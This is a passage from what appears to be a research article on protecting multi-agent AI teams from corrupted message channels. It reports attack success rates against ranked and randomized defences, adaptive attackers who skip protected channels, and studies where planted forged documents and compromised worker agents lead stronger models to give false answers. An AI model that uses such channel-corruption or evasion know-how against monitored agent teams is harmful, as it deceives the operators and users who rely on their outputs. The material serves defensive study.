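| 5 | 47% | 50% |

The attacker's advantage over random attacks disappears when five channels are attacked. Li and colleagues explain that two of the eight topologies have no more than five channels, so both attackers hit all of them. This explains the equal results in those two topologies, but not why random attacks did slightly better overall. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but ranking channels individually also doesn't necessarily identify the best set of five to attack.

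In the next experiment, the defender could protect two channels and the attacker could corrupt three. One attacker knew the ranking but not the defence, and attacked the top three channels. Against a defender who protected the top two, it succeeded between 7 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the topology. A second attacker also knew which channels were protected, so it skipped them and attacked the next three. It succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the worst case, but only about 14 per cent in the hybrid network and 7 per cent in the mesh.

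Li and colleagues then let the defender choose the protected channels at random before each run. The second attacker knew the rule for choosing them but not which ones were chosen. These figures are averages for the chain, ring and hub with two models.

| Channels protected | Attacker knows only the ranking | Attacker adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Any two at random | 14.7% | 55.0% |
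| Two of the top three at random | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two of the top four at random | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| The top one, plus another from the top three | 12.8% | 59.4% |
| The top one, plus another from the top four | 10.0% | 55.3% |

Protecting two of the top four channels, chosen at random, worked best against the attacker who adapts but was slightly worse against the one who does not. It is the better choice if the chance that the attacker will adapt is more than about one in four. The averages rest on three random draws for each combination of model and topology, so differences of a few points mean little.

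The first row of the table also shows a weakness in the ranking. If protection works, the first attacker can get false messages through only on the third-ranked channel, and it succeeds 9.2 per cent of the time. The second attacker also attacks any channels ranked just below that one, and it succeeds 58.3 per cent of the time. Most of its success must therefore come from the lower-ranked channels or from attacking several channels together. As with power lines, ranking channels individually can miss dangerous combinations.

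In practice, an attacker may not be able to reach the most harmful channels. When Li and colleagues limited the attacker to channels that users or outside data can influence, protecting the top-ranked of these lowered the attacker's success rate in the hub from 16.3 to 10.4 per cent. The same protection made little or no difference in the chain, ring, hybrid and mesh, where the rate was already 5 per cent or less.

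### What solving the game would add

MESA's score is a heuristic that does not calculate how an attacker would respond to the defence, so the resulting placement is not an equilibrium. The general formula from He and colleagues for attacks on agent teams covers only the attacker, who changes a component to do as much harm as possible. A Stackelberg model would add a defender who moves first and allows for the attacker's response. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes such models for allocating AI oversight more generally.

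In teams this small, an operator could measure the necessary losses directly. The hybrid team has 14 channels, so there are 469 ways to corrupt one, two or three of them. Running the 20 customer-service tasks under each attack would take 9,380 runs, compared with about 240,000 for the whole MESA study. If protection always works, attacking a set of channels T against a defence D causes the loss L(T∖D), where T∖D is the set of attacked channels that D leaves unprotected. The operator can therefore use the same runs to calculate the loss from every attack against each of the 91 ways to protect two channels. A linear program can then find the maximin probabilities for choosing among those defences.

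This solution would protect each channel according to its part in the most damaging combinations, instead of protecting the top four equally. It would also limit the average loss from any attack on up to three channels, as long as the attacker's messages were no more persuasive than those in the tests. The operator could weight mistakes differently, whereas MESA counts a wrongly approved $20 refund the same as a $20,000 one.

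The method could also measure how critical each agent is. An attacker who takes over an agent controls every channel leaving it, so the agent's compromise value is the value of compromising all those channels together, which may be high even if no single channel matters much. *MAS-Shield* (2025) describes a defence that uses the topology to pick critical agents and concentrates its checks on them. Topology alone may not be enough to identify these agents, since it was hardly better than chance at picking critical channels in the customer-service test.

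Larger networks need faster methods. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Stackelberg game in which a defender places sensors on physical routes such as corridors. The defender has limited money and computing capacity and must keep the chance of a false alarm below a set level. Finding the best visible placement is NP-hard, even if all sensors are perfect and cost the same.

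Lin and colleagues compared two shortcuts for placing sensors with the best possible placement in 3,500 small cases. The first shortcut, adding the most useful sensor at each step, fell short of the best placement by an average of 42.9 per cent of the defender's payoff range. The second started with too many sensors, removed some to fit the limits and then tried improvements. Its average shortfall was 3.6 per cent. Protecting the top channels on a fixed list is even simpler than the first shortcut, because it doesn't recalculate the value of the remaining channels after each choice.

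If the defender places the sensors at random and hides the result, even the attacker's best route is hard to find. Suppose the defender puts one perfect sensor on either of two links with equal probability. A route through both links is never clear, because one of them always has the sensor, but multiplying each link's one-half chance of being clear would wrongly give a one-quarter chance. The same problem would arise for a message that has to pass through several channels with randomly placed monitors.

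### Stronger models

Li and colleagues studied models with at most 27 billion parameters, and their main tests of the ranking and the detector used models with at most 9 billion. Stronger models resist some attacks much better. In Hagag and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 agents completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful web-browsing tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks, however the team of agents was designed.

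However, neither Chataigner and colleagues nor *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* found that larger models consistently resisted false or biased messages better than smaller ones. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested teams built on ten different models and found them highly vulnerable to attacks that included compromised and colluding agents.

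A strong model also can't check evidence it never sees. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, simulated a chain in which an attacker tried to persuade a worker agent of a false answer, and the worker then reported to a second agent. They tested five models as the second agent, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. When the attacker had corrupted the worker, these models gave the wrong final answer 94.7 to 98.0 per cent of the time. The models made no mistakes when the worker was honest or when they could see the original record.

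A team of agents can fail for reasons other than their interaction, so Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works, call for comparisons that remove the interaction and check whether the failure remains. Wang and Mannby made such a comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by planting forged documents among its files. Opus 5 gave the forged answer to 1 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, to 75 when it relied on a report from a cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, and to none when another copy of Opus 5 wrote the report.

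The forgeries contained two signs that a careful reader could notice. Opus 5 mentioned the missing source details every time it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports included this warning in only 96 of 180 cases. Reading the files directly isn't always enough, though. With a simpler forgery, Opus 5 gave the false answer to 31 questions when the signs were present and to 175 when Wang and Mannby removed them.

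Simple instructions reduced the number of forged answers the team gave, which was 15 out of 40 questions in one test. Requiring the cheaper model to quote the original record reduced this to three, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to one. Becker and colleagues also recommend telling agents to be sceptical as an easy first defence. An operator can give such instructions to every agent without first deciding which channels matter most.

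These results suggest that chains of stronger models are fragile for the same reason, but they don't show whether MESA would still rank the channels correctly. Li and colleagues used the same model for every agent in a team, whereas companies often combine a strong model with cheaper ones. In such a team, the weakest reader's outgoing channels may need the most protection. MESA's clean tests might not reveal this, because the cheaper models in Wang and Mannby's tests caused no errors when the files contained no forgeries.
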